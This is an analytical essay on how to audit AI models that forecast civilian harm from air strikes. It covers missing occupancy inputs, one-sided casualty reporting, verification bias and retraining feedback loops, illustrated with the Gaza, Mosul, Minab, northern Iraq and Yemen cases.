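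An individual assessment doesn't rule out the phone formula, because an officer can consider each house separately and still estimate its occupancy from figures for the whole sector. The IDF could support its claim of greater accuracy by publishing predicted and actual deaths, but Just Security reports that even when the IDF reviewed its attacks, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military's use of AI there had more to do with speed than accuracy.

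Some checks would not have needed access to the ground. Just Security argues that the IDF could watch any building in Gaza within minutes, though it expects the IDF to answer that better intelligence wasn't always feasible early in the war. Analysts could have picked some houses at random, watched people enter and leave for a day, and compared their counts with the formula's estimates. They would have missed anyone who stayed indoors, but if 15 people had come out of a house estimated to hold 5, the error would have been obvious.

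### Mosul and Minab

Occupancy was also the missing input in the March 2017 strike on al-Jadidah in Mosul, which Brigadier General Richardson approved without knowing that more than 100 civilians were in the building. Any model that multiplies the number of occupants by each person's risk of death predicts zero deaths when the number entered is zero, however well it represents the bomb. The military investigator found that Richardson would have refused the strike had he known the civilians were there, which suggests that he did not deliberately choose a low figure.

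The attackers didn't know about the explosives in the house either, which makes the error harder to divide between causes. In a hypothetical building with 100 people, suppose the bomb alone would kill 5% and the bomb plus hidden explosives would kill 95%. If the planner knows about neither the people nor the explosives, the forecast is 0 deaths. Correcting the occupancy first raises it to 5, and adding the explosives raises it to 95, so the explosives seem to account for 90 deaths. If the evaluator adds the explosives first, the forecast stays at 0, and the occupancy seems to account for all 95. Both calculations are valid, so the evaluator should fix the order before seeing the results or report the full error of 95 deaths as the joint effect of the two missing facts.

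At Minab, in southern Iran, the error was in identifying the building. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Its account of the Pentagon's internal investigation comes from anonymous officials who took part.

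US intelligence had reportedly identified the site years earlier as a military compound and never corrected the entry. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The US military therefore had information pointing to the error for about seven years.

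The Pentagon has not published its findings. In early March, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a conclusion. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. By October senior officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Pentagon had still not named a cause, according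 to the Russian outlet 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

The main independent finding comes from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Iranian outlet Tehran Times reported in *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* that the mission also found no evidence of military use of the school that day.

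The evidence about AI's role is much weaker than the evidence about the stale entry. Planners fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

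Maven may have contributed to the strike by speeding up target preparation. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and officials said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. But the same officials blamed a rushed war plan and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Palantir has since added a function to look for facts that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had caught some anomalies. That suggests software could have helped, but doesn't establish that AI caused the strike.

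Minab is also not a test of an AI model of civilian deaths. The available accounts don't include a casualty estimate for the site or show that AI produced one. If planners did calculate one for a military building, a better blast model would not have corrected the main error.

### How to audit the inputs

An audit requires the inputs as they stood when the force made the forecast. The file should hold the image or database entry itself, because a link may later lead to a corrected version. It should also include the date of each source, the name of the person who entered each figure, and every earlier run. If a planner enters 12 people, sees a forecast of 6 deaths, and reruns the model with 4 people, the first run may be the most useful record in the file. The alleged late additions at Kaiser show why the time of each entry matters. Storage that reveals any later change would protect the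 record of those times.

Next, the auditors pick a random sample of all strikes, including those after which nobody reported harm, and work out the inputs again from other sources. For a building, those might be recent commercial satellite images, school registers, or interviews with former neighbours. The auditors shouldn't see the planner's figure or the number of dead, because someone who knows that seven people died will look for at least seven occupants. They also need sources that the planner didn't use, since checking an old census against itself would confirm every outdated figure.

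Auditors should estimate two occupant counts for each building, the number of people the planners could have known about at the time and the number who were there. Suppose the information available before the invented strike pointed to 8 occupants. Given that count, the model would have predicted 4 deaths. Of the 4 deaths that the wrong input left out of the forecast, 2 were missing because the planners did not use available information, and 2 because of facts that nobody could reasonably have known. A commander is more clearly at fault for the first 2 omissions, although all 4 are forecast errors.

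The sample can also help detect strategic entry. One sign of it is that the independent figures exceed the planners' figures by much more for strikes just below an approval limit than for other strikes. Many estimates just below the limit are weaker evidence, because planners may legitimately switch to a smaller weapon to get under it. If auditors find the larger gap, they can check who entered the planners' figures for those strikes and how often they changed them.

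Once they have corrected inputs, the evaluators rerun the same version of the model with the same settings and no retraining. In the hypothetical case of 1,000 strikes, 52 harmful strikes against 40 predicted would give an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.3. Suppose the auditors correct the inputs for a random sample of 100 strikes and the average forecast rises from 4% to 6%. If that average held for all 1,000 strikes, the expected number of harmful strikes would be 60 and the ratio would be 0.87. The full system predicted too little harm, but the model might predict slightly too much when it has the right inputs.

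A sample of 100 is too small to settle that. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the 95% interval for the expected total runs from about 45 to 75, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2, before allowing for chance variation in the 52. The invented audit gives fairly good evidence that the inputs made the forecasts too low, but it doesn't show whether the model itself is biased.

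Correct inputs can make a learned model's predictions worse. Suppose developers trained the model on accurate death counts, but with occupant counts that planners had habitually halved. If the true risk was 25% per person, the model would have learned a risk of about 50% per recorded person. Given the true occupancy, it would predict about twice as many deaths as occur. The rerun would count the excess as model error, although bad training inputs caused it. Evaluators therefore also need to see the training inputs, and developers may have to refit the model before anyone corrects the figures planners enter.

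When no second source exists for a building, the evaluator can run the model over the whole plausible range of inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. If the invented building could have held between 4 and 20 people, each with a 50% risk of death, the model would predict between 2 and 10 deaths, and the 7 that occurred would not count against it. The evaluator can also work backwards from the 7 deaths to the 14 occupants needed to predict them, which is a plausible number for a block of flats. A guard hut with room for 5 gives a forecast of at most 2.5, so an error in the planner's occupancy figure can't explain 7 deaths. Either some of the dead were outside the hut, or the model or the death count is wrong.

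## What one-sided reports do to a calibration test

Correct inputs don't help an evaluator much if the outcome data are wrong. In the hypothetical case of 1,000 strikes, the model predicted that 40 would kill at least one civilian. If the attacker reports 40 such strikes, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 and the model looks well calibrated. But the attacker would also report 40 if 200 strikes had killed civilians and it had found out about only a fifth of them.

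### The reported-rate equation

The share of strikes that the attacker reports as harmful depends on three quantities. The true harm rate, p, is the share of strikes that killed a civilian. The detection rate, d, is the share of those harmful strikes that the attacker records as harmful. The false-report rate, f, is the share of harmless strikes that it records as harmful by mistake. The reported rate is then

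r = dp + f(1 − p)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect blood tests, as in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021). Many combinations of the three quantities give the same reported rate. Each row of this table would produce about 40 reports in the invented case:

| Truly harmful strikes | Detection rate | False-report rate | True observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
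| 20 | 100% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 100 | 31% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 20% | 0% | 5 |
| 400 | 10% | 0% | 10 |

More strikes would not settle which row is true. If there are no false reports, each strike has a probability of dp of appearing in the attacker's records, where p is the true rate and d is the fraction the attacker detects. That probability is 4% if p is 4% and the attacker detects everything, and also 4% if p is 20% and it detects a fifth. Any set of reports is equally likely in both cases, so even a million strikes would establish the reported rate very precisely without distinguishing between them. Statisticians say that p is not identifiable from such data.

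Sorting the strikes by forecast doesn't help either. If every forecast were a fifth of the true risk, and the attacker detected a fifth of the harmful strikes at every level of risk, a calibration curve drawn from its reports would look perfect.

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with medical records, which list the diseases doctors diagnosed but not the ones they missed. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that an unlabelled case is either truly negative or a positive that nobody selected for labelling. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lists assumptions that would make the true rate identifiable, such as that some recognisable kind of case is always positive.

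In war, that might be a direct hit on a crowded block of flats. Suppose 10 of the invented strikes were of this kind and the attacker reported 8 of them, a detection rate of 80%. If the same rate applied to every harmful strike, the 40 reports would imply 50 harmful strikes. But a collapsed block of flats is much easier to notice than the death of one shepherd. If the attacker detected only 10% of the smaller incidents, its other 32 reports would imply 320 harmful strikes, for a total of 330. Bekker and colleagues warn that detection often varies with severity in this way, since patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor and be diagnosed.

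### Working back from the reports

An evaluator who knew the detection and false-report rates could rearrange the equation to get the true rate:

p = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. It gives an estimated true rate of 20% when the reported rate is 4%, the detection rate is 20% and there are no false reports. With a false-report rate of 1%, the estimate falls to about 16%.

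False reports matter more than their rate suggests, because most strikes in the invented case kill no civilians. If there were 960 such strikes, a false-report rate of 1% would add about 10 reports, a quarter of the attacker's total. Similarly, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) found that errors in only 4% of outcomes might overturn a finding that COMPAS, an American score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, was equally well calibrated across racial groups.

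The detection rate has to come from a source other than the attacker's reports, and a small check leaves it very uncertain. If outsiders documented 50 harmful strikes in the invented case and found 10 of them in the attacker's records, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. The true harm rate could then be anywhere from 12% to 40%, even if the reported rate were exact. Documenting another 50 harmful strikes would improve the estimate more than collecting another thousand reports from the attacker.

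The estimator can also give a negative harm rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens when the reported rate is lower than the false-report rate. Results are harder to interpret when no harm is reported. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested language models that check the work of AI systems handling customers' transactions. In one set of cases the checker flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that nobody could bound the true failure rate without independent data from people. That is right if the detection rate is unknown, because the checker could have missed every failure. But if an outside study had shown that an attacker detected 20% of harmful strikes, and the attacker reported no harm from 1,000 strikes, the true harm rate would be below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

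### Bounds without guessing

The attacker may also say which strikes it examined. In the invented case, suppose it examined 150, confirmed civilian deaths in 40, found none in the other 110, and never examined the remaining 850. Even if the evaluator accepts every finding, the number of harmful strikes could be anywhere from 40, if none of the 850 killed a civilian, to 890, if all of them did. The true harm rate is therefore between 4% and 89%, and the observed-to-expected ratio is between 1 and about 22.

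The bounds are 85 percentage points apart because nobody examined 85% of the strikes. Manski and Molinari (2020) made the same calculation in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people by 6 April 2020, so without assumptions about everyone else, the bounds on its infection rate were at least 99.5 points apart. Manski and Molinari wrote that the tests revealed "almost nothing" about the rate in the population.

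Assumptions about the unexamined strikes narrow the bounds, but each one can be wrong:

| Assumption about the 850 unexamined strikes | True harm rate | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–89% | The attacker's own findings are wrong |
| They were harmful no more often than the examined strikes | 4–27% | The attacker examined what it could film and skipped collapsed buildings |
| Their odds of harm were within a factor of 2 of those for examined strikes | 17–40% | The attacker was good at choosing which strikes to examine |
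| They were harmful exactly as often as the examined strikes | 27% | The attacker did not choose at random |
| None of them was harmful | 4% | The attacker missed a single harmful strike |

The 27% is the share of examined strikes that were harmful (40 of 150). Manski and Molinari found a similar assumption highly credible for COVID-19, because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. It narrowed the bounds on the infection rate in Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%. The assumption is also plausible for air strikes if the attacker opens an inquiry when somebody alleges harm. But an attacker without troops on the ground may hear least about the places where it killed the most people.

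The factor-of-2 limit comes from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), which applies it to cases with the same recorded characteristics. For the examined strikes, the odds of harm are 40 to 110, or 0.36. Halving and doubling those odds gives a harm rate between 15% and 42% for the unexamined strikes, and adding the 40 known cases of harm gives 17–40% overall. The lower bound rises so much because the assumption rules out very safe unexamined strikes. A force that investigates every serious allegation might reasonably object to that assumption. For the true harm rate to be 5% or less, though, the odds of harm would have to be at least 30 times higher in the examined strikes than in the others, and the attacker's defenders would have to argue that its screening was that good. The data can't settle this, because any limit on how much the odds differ has to come from outside the data.

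All these figures also depend on the attacker being right about the 110 strikes in which it found no deaths. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative virus tests were wrong. If between 10% and 40% of the 110 findings were also wrong, and the unexamined strikes were no more dangerous than the examined ones, the bounds would widen from 4–27% to 5–56%.

Wide bounds can still be useful. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used different assumptions from Manski and Molinari's. Early in the pandemic, its bounds were tight enough to rule out a fatality rate among the infected about as low as flu's. For strikes, the lower bound is more useful because it requires only that the confirmed cases are real, and an attacker has little reason to invent civilian deaths. If the attacker in the hypothetical case had confirmed 80 harmful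 strikes when the model predicted 40, the model's prediction would have been too low, whatever happened in the other strikes. One-sided reports can therefore show that a model is too optimistic, but they can't show that it is accurate, even if the attacker confirms exactly the 40 predicted.

Missing outcomes can also make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. In an example like one of Mansouri's, researchers know the outcomes for a quarter of a population, and half of those are events. One model always predicts an event and the other never does, so each is wrong in half the known cases. If none of the unknown cases is an event, the model that never predicts one is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the other for 87.5%. If all the unknown cases are events, the figures are reversed.

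### Looking harder where the forecast is high

So far the attacker's detection rate has been the same for every forecast. An attacker is more likely to check a strike that its own model rated as dangerous, and this distorts the test further. Take a second invented set of 1,000 strikes, with no false reports:

| | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 800 | 200 |
| Predicted harm rate | 2% | 30% |
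| True harm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| Reported harm rate | 1% | 24% |

The model's high forecasts were right, and its low forecasts were a fifth of the true risk. An evaluator who took the attacker's reports as the truth would instead conclude that the model overestimated the risk at both levels, by a factor of 2 for the low forecasts and by a quarter for the high ones. In total, the model predicted 76 harmful strikes and the attacker reported 56, but 140 occurred.

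The reports also make the model look better at ranking strikes. Its AUC is 0.85 against the reports but only 0.63 against the true outcomes, because the attacker found most of the harm it reported by looking where the model predicted harm.

Doctors call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 for diagnostic tests, where patients who test positive are more likely to have the further test that establishes whether they are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to what machine-learning researchers call selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes are available.

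Detection can also vary between places for reasons unrelated to the forecast. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), a model that made no correction for bias in diagnosis had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 in the reference group of patients but 1.33 in the underserved group. Its AUC in the underserved group was 0.71, the same as that of a model with perfect data, so checking how well it ranked patients would not have revealed the problem. A strike model could similarly underestimate harm in districts where the phone network has failed and few allegations get out.

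### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes also proposed a remedy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

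The correction applies the cancer rate among the people who had a biopsy to everyone with the same scan result. For abnormal scans, that gives 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cancers. For normal scans, it gives 400 × 5/40, or 50. The scan caught 67 of about 117 cancers, so its sensitivity is 57%.

The same method works for the second invented set of strikes if the attacker discloses which ones it examined. Suppose its detection rates were 10% and 80% because it examined 80 of the 800 low-forecast strikes and 160 of the 200 high-forecast ones. It found 8 harmful strikes among the 80 and 48 among the 160. The correction gives

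800 × 8/80 + 200 × 48/160 = 80 + 60 = 140

which is the true number. The evaluator needs the full list of examined strikes for this, including those where the attacker found nothing. A list of the 56 harmful strikes would not be enough.

Discarding the unexamined strikes would have given the right harm rates for the two forecasts, 10% and 30%, but the wrong overall ratio of actual to predicted harm. The ratio was 1.1 for the 240 examined strikes, with 56 harmful and about 50 predicted, but 1.8 for all 1,000. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, found much the same in simulations. When the chance of seeing an outcome depended only on recorded features, a calibration curve drawn from the visible cases remained accurate, but measures of discrimination did not.

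Calibration failed when the chance of observing a case depended on its outcome. In one scenario, researchers see every case without the event but only half of those with it. A group with a true risk of 50% then appears to have a risk of 33%, and a perfectly calibrated model seems to predict too many events. An attacker would produce the same distortion by quietly dropping half the inquiries that were heading towards a finding of harm.

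The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that examined and unexamined cases with the same forecast are alike. If the attacker examined low-forecast strikes only after an allegation of harm, the 80 it looked at were probably worse than the other 720. Zhou extended the method to allow for this, as Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain. The evaluator states how much more likely a harmful case was to be in the examined group than a harmless one, and uses a range of values because nobody knows the exact figure. For the 800 low-forecast strikes in the invented set:

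| Chance of examining a harmful strike, compared with a harmless one | Estimated harmful strikes | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 145 | 18% |
| Equal | 80 | 10% |
| Five times as high | 17 | 2% |

The attacker's reports alone can't show whether the model's forecast of 2% was accurate. If the attacker was five times as likely to examine a harmful strike as a harmless one, the forecast was about right. If it was half as likely, because harmful strikes tended to be in places it couldn't reach, the forecast was too low by a factor of nine.

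The choice of assumption also matters with real data. Arifin and Yusof use records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom had the invasive test that establishes whether they have coronary artery disease. Among those 471, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5%. The estimate fell to 82% with the Begg–Greenes correction and to 71% with a method that lets the decision to test depend on the disease itself.

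The correction also becomes unstable when examiners find few harmful cases among those with low forecasts. In Cronin and Vickers's cancer example, sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if examiners find one cancer in that group instead of two. They also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their disease status checked. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected values fell between 0.58 and 0.86, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people with complete outcomes. In the second invented set of strikes, each of the 8 harmful low-forecast strikes the attacker found stands for 10. If the attacker had examined only 8 low-forecast strikes, each harmful one would stand for 100, and finding none would have led the evaluator to estimate that there were none.

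The correction also doesn't fix findings that are themselves wrong. If the attacker examined a strike only by watching video of a collapsed building, and recorded no deaths because no bodies were visible, the method would spread that error to all the similar strikes nobody examined. Choosing at random which strikes to follow up would deal with the selection problem, but somebody would still have to search the rubble to find out how many people died.

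### Strikes that commanders rejected

A strike that a commander rejected has no outcome to find, whereas an investigator could in principle learn what happened in a strike that was carried out but never examined. Courts have the same difficulty with scores that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem also affects lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate a scoring algorithm is for everyone who applies.

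In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 proposed strikes a 20% chance of killing civilians, and exactly 20 of them would. The commander watches live video before each strike and rejects 25 because she sees signs of civilians, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones. The other 75 strikes go ahead, and 5 of them kill civilians, against 15 predicted. The forecasts were correct for all 100 proposals, but the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of three among the strikes carried out.

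The comparison is valid for measuring how often approved strikes cause harm under the present system. It becomes dangerous if the force decides that the model is too cautious, divides its forecasts by three, and then drops the video check to save time. The harm rate would then return to 20%, while the adjusted forecast would still be 7%.

If a strike is rejected, analysts could still test the occupancy estimate by watching the building at the time the strike would have happened and counting the people, but they can't observe how many would have died.

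### When the estimate changes the strike

A high estimate may also lead planners to use a smaller bomb or wait until people have left for work. If the change reduces the harm, the original estimate can look too high. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine. A model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the collapse doesn't happen. The model then seems to have overestimated the risk, and it looks less accurate the better the treatment worked.

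In the invented case, suppose 50 of the original plans each had a 40% forecast chance of killing civilians, for an expected total of 20 harmful strikes. Planners then change the weapon or the hour for all 50, and only 5 of the strikes kill civilians. The observed-to-expected ratio for the original forecasts is 0.25, even if every forecast was right about the plan it described.

This is why the invented force has to make a new forecast after a change of weapon, aim point or time. The rule only covers recorded changes. If a crew circles for ten minutes until some children have left the street, the risk falls but the file stays the same. A low forecast can also raise the risk. If planners see a forecast of 1% and cancel the surveillance they would normally have ordered, they may cause deaths that the forecast assumed the surveillance would prevent.

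*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) deals with such effects by comparing each forecast with the outcome that would have occurred without treatment, which it estimates partly from untreated patients. To do the same, a force would need comparable strikes that it carried out unchanged despite a high estimate. A force that always takes precautions will have no such strikes, and nobody should ask it to stop taking precautions for the sake of the data. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest trials in which some hospitals, chosen at random, use the model and others don't. Armed forces could likewise assign the software to units at random, provided every unit kept its usual precautions. Such a trial would show whether using the software reduces harm, but not whether its probabilities are correct.

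Perfect calibration can be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the doctors either did not change their treatment or changed it only for patients to whom it made no difference. The same reasoning suggests that if the first forecasts for a set of strike plans exactly matched the final harm, the warnings probably didn't save anyone.

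### Retraining on the reports

Developers usually update a model by training it on recent outcomes. If those outcomes are the attacker's reports, the model learns to predict what the attacker will report. In the version of the invented case in which 200 of the 1,000 strikes were harmful, an original model that predicted 20% would have been correct. The attacker detected a fifth of the harmful strikes, so the training data record only 40 strikes as harmful, and the retrained model predicts 4%.

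The effect grows if the attacker searches less after low forecasts. In this invented sequence, the true harm rate stays at 20%, and detection never falls below 5% because residents report some deaths whatever the forecast was:

| Round | Forecast | Detection rate | Reported rate | Apparent observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |
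| 4 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 1.0 |

In each of the first three rounds, the reports make the model's forecasts look too high, which seems to give the developers a reason to lower them. By the fourth round, the model passes the calibration test even though the true harm rate is 20 times its forecast. The sequence also assumes that the true rate stays constant, but it could rise, because commanders who see forecasts of 1% may approve strikes they would once have refused.

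Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can badly distort the record. In their mathematical model, one police officer covers two districts. Each day the officer visits one at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and only crimes the officer discovers enter the record. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. If the rates are identical, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and the initial records. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. An attacker with one investigation team could likewise end up finding civilian deaths in only one district.

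One-sided reports can do damage even when the model doesn't influence events. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of this in which a single round of retraining on visible outcomes moves a model as far from the correct one as its settings allow. The paper's remedy is to train the model on a near-worst-case loss for the hidden cases, using limits on the probability of each outcome. This keeps the model within a known distance of the correct one, and in the paper's lending experiments it performed almost as well as training on complete data. The distance depends on how tight the limits are, so the method would give little protection to an evaluator who couldn't rule out any rate of harm between 0% and 100% for the unexamined strikes.

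Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining in general. He argues that it can stabilize even when a model strongly influences its own data, as long as some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the invented sequence, that part is the 5% of harmful strikes that residents always bring to light. Because of those strikes, the forecasts stop falling at 1%, but their stability doesn't show that 1% is accurate.

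Just Security described how low counts lead commanders to expect too little harm, and it also proposed using machine learning to improve the estimates. A model trained on those same counts would also underestimate harm. Developers can avoid this by excluding the attacker's reports from the training data unless they have an independent estimate of how much harm the reports miss.

### Reports by the side that was hit

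The reported-rate equation also applies to reports from the authorities in the place under attack. Their detection rate may be higher because they have access to the hospitals and the bodies, but their false-report rate may be higher too.

A casualty list that doesn't separate civilians from fighters can make a correct model appear to underestimate the risk to civilians. Suppose that in the invented case 40 strikes killed civilians, 300 killed only fighters and 660 killed nobody. A health ministry records 90% of the deadly strikes but doesn't note who was a combatant. Its list covers 36 of the strikes that killed civilians and 270 of those that killed only fighters. An evaluator who counted everyone on the list as a civilian would find 306 harmful strikes against 40 predicted and conclude that the model had underestimated the risk almost eightfold. The false-report rate is 28% (270 of the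 960 strikes that killed no civilians), although the ministry hasn't invented any deaths. The attacker can make the reverse error by presuming that dead men of military age were fighters, which lowers its detection rate.

Hospitals may also stop recording casualties. If 100 strikes kill civilians in each half of a year, but hospitals record 90 of them in the first half and only 30 in the second because bombing has closed most wards, reported harm falls by two-thirds even though actual harm has not changed. A model introduced in July would then wrongly appear to have reduced civilian harm.

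Missed deaths and false reports can cancel out in the total. If 200 of 1,000 strikes cause harm, a party that detects 60% of those and falsely reports harm in 10% of the rest will file 120 true reports and 80 false ones. The reported harm rate then matches the true rate of 20%, even though 80 harmful strikes are missing. The total would pass a calibration test, but a model trained on these reports would learn to misidentify which strikes are dangerous.

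Reports from both sides can sometimes provide lower and upper bounds on the true harm rate. If the attacker in the invented case had confirmed 25 harmful strikes, and the ministry's list of everyone killed covered 306, the bounds would be 2.5% and 31%. The lower bound holds if the attacker's confirmed cases are real, but the upper bound holds only if the ministry's list misses no more harmful strikes than it wrongly includes, which becomes harder to believe as the hospitals close.

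## How far official and independent casualty counts differ

In northern Iraq, a ground survey found that air strikes killed civilians 31 times as often as the US-led coalition had acknowledged. In Yemen in 2025, the official American death toll was about two-thirds of independent counts. The Iraqi gap looks larger partly because the Iraqi figures measure the share of strikes that killed civilians, while the Yemeni figures measure total deaths, most of which came from two attacks.

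### A ground survey in northern Iraq

Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, describe visiting the site of every air strike they could identify in three areas that ISIS had controlled, 103 sites in all. The areas were the centre of Shura, a small town that largely emptied during heavy fighting; the centre of Qaiyara, a suburban municipality; and Aden, a densely packed neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. The two journalists mapped each area door to door, interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They checked every alleged death with local administrators, security forces or health officials. They excluded artillery fire and damage from close-quarters ground fighting.

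The Iraqi Air Force had bombed the same places, so Khan and Gopal also had to work out whose strikes they were looking at. US Air Force analysts in Qatar compared the 103 sites with the coalition's strike log. They classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log showed one within 50 metres. Khan and Gopal calculated the results for that rule and for a looser one:

| Distance from a logged strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
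|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 metres | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
| Up to 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |

By the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157 (0.6%).

Thirty strikes is a small sample. If they had been drawn at random from the whole campaign, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of strikes that killed civilians would run from about 8% to 39%, and even 8% is 12 times the coalition's rate. But Khan and Gopal chose three populated places. Strikes on fighters in open country probably kill fewer civilians, so one in five may be too high for the campaign as a whole. It may also be too low, because the survey left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call in strikes.

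A survey on foot has other sources of error. A bomb that fell in a field leaves little to find a year later, so the journalists may have missed some harmless strikes, which would raise the measured share of harmful ones. Neighbours may also describe a fighter as a civilian, although Khan and Gopal tried to guard against this by identifying the houses where ISIS members had lived.

A more basic weakness of the coalition's 0.6% is that it counts any strike nobody investigated as having killed no civilians, because it is the share of all strikes with a confirmed civilian death. Airwars reported that three weeks after the survey came out, the coalition had not yet responded publicly.

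If the true rate was one in five and there were no false reports, the reported-rate equation implies that the coalition detected about 3% of its harmful strikes. If the true rate across the whole campaign was only 5%, it would have detected about 13%. In both cases, a model that forecast a 0.6% risk for every strike would match the coalition's records almost exactly.

### The American report on Yemen

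From 15 March to 6 May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls northern Yemen, in a campaign called Operation Rough Rider. In August 2026 the renamed Department of Defense published the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025. All the casualties it confirms for that year come from three attacks in Yemen:

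| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Saada | 68 | 47 |
| Total | | 153 | 243 |

The department applies a "more likely than not" standard when deciding whether civilian casualties occurred. In all three cases, the unit involved relied on intelligence, imagery and open sources. It did not visit the site or interview witnesses, which the department attributes to the area being contested. As of 1 February 2026, US Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen that non-governmental organisations had reported.

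The figures for Saada, 68 killed and 47 injured, come from the department's table. The department's text reverses them. The table is almost certainly right, because the total of 153 depends on it and other sources give the same figures. But an evaluator who copied the text's figures into a strike-by-strike record would undercount deaths by 21, about a seventh of the official toll.

The close match with other sources may be weak evidence that the American figures are accurate. The Saada strike hit a detention centre for African migrants. According to Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2025), the Houthi interior ministry said that the centre held 115 people, of whom 68 died and 47 were injured. The American table has the same numbers. Airwars also lists 68 dead, with 47 to 65 injured, and its 81 sources include a Houthi-run television channel and civil-defence crews. Since the American unit neither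 went to Saada nor interviewed anyone, the department probably took its figures from open sources that had got them from the Houthi authorities. If so, all three matching counts rest on a single count by the side that was hit.

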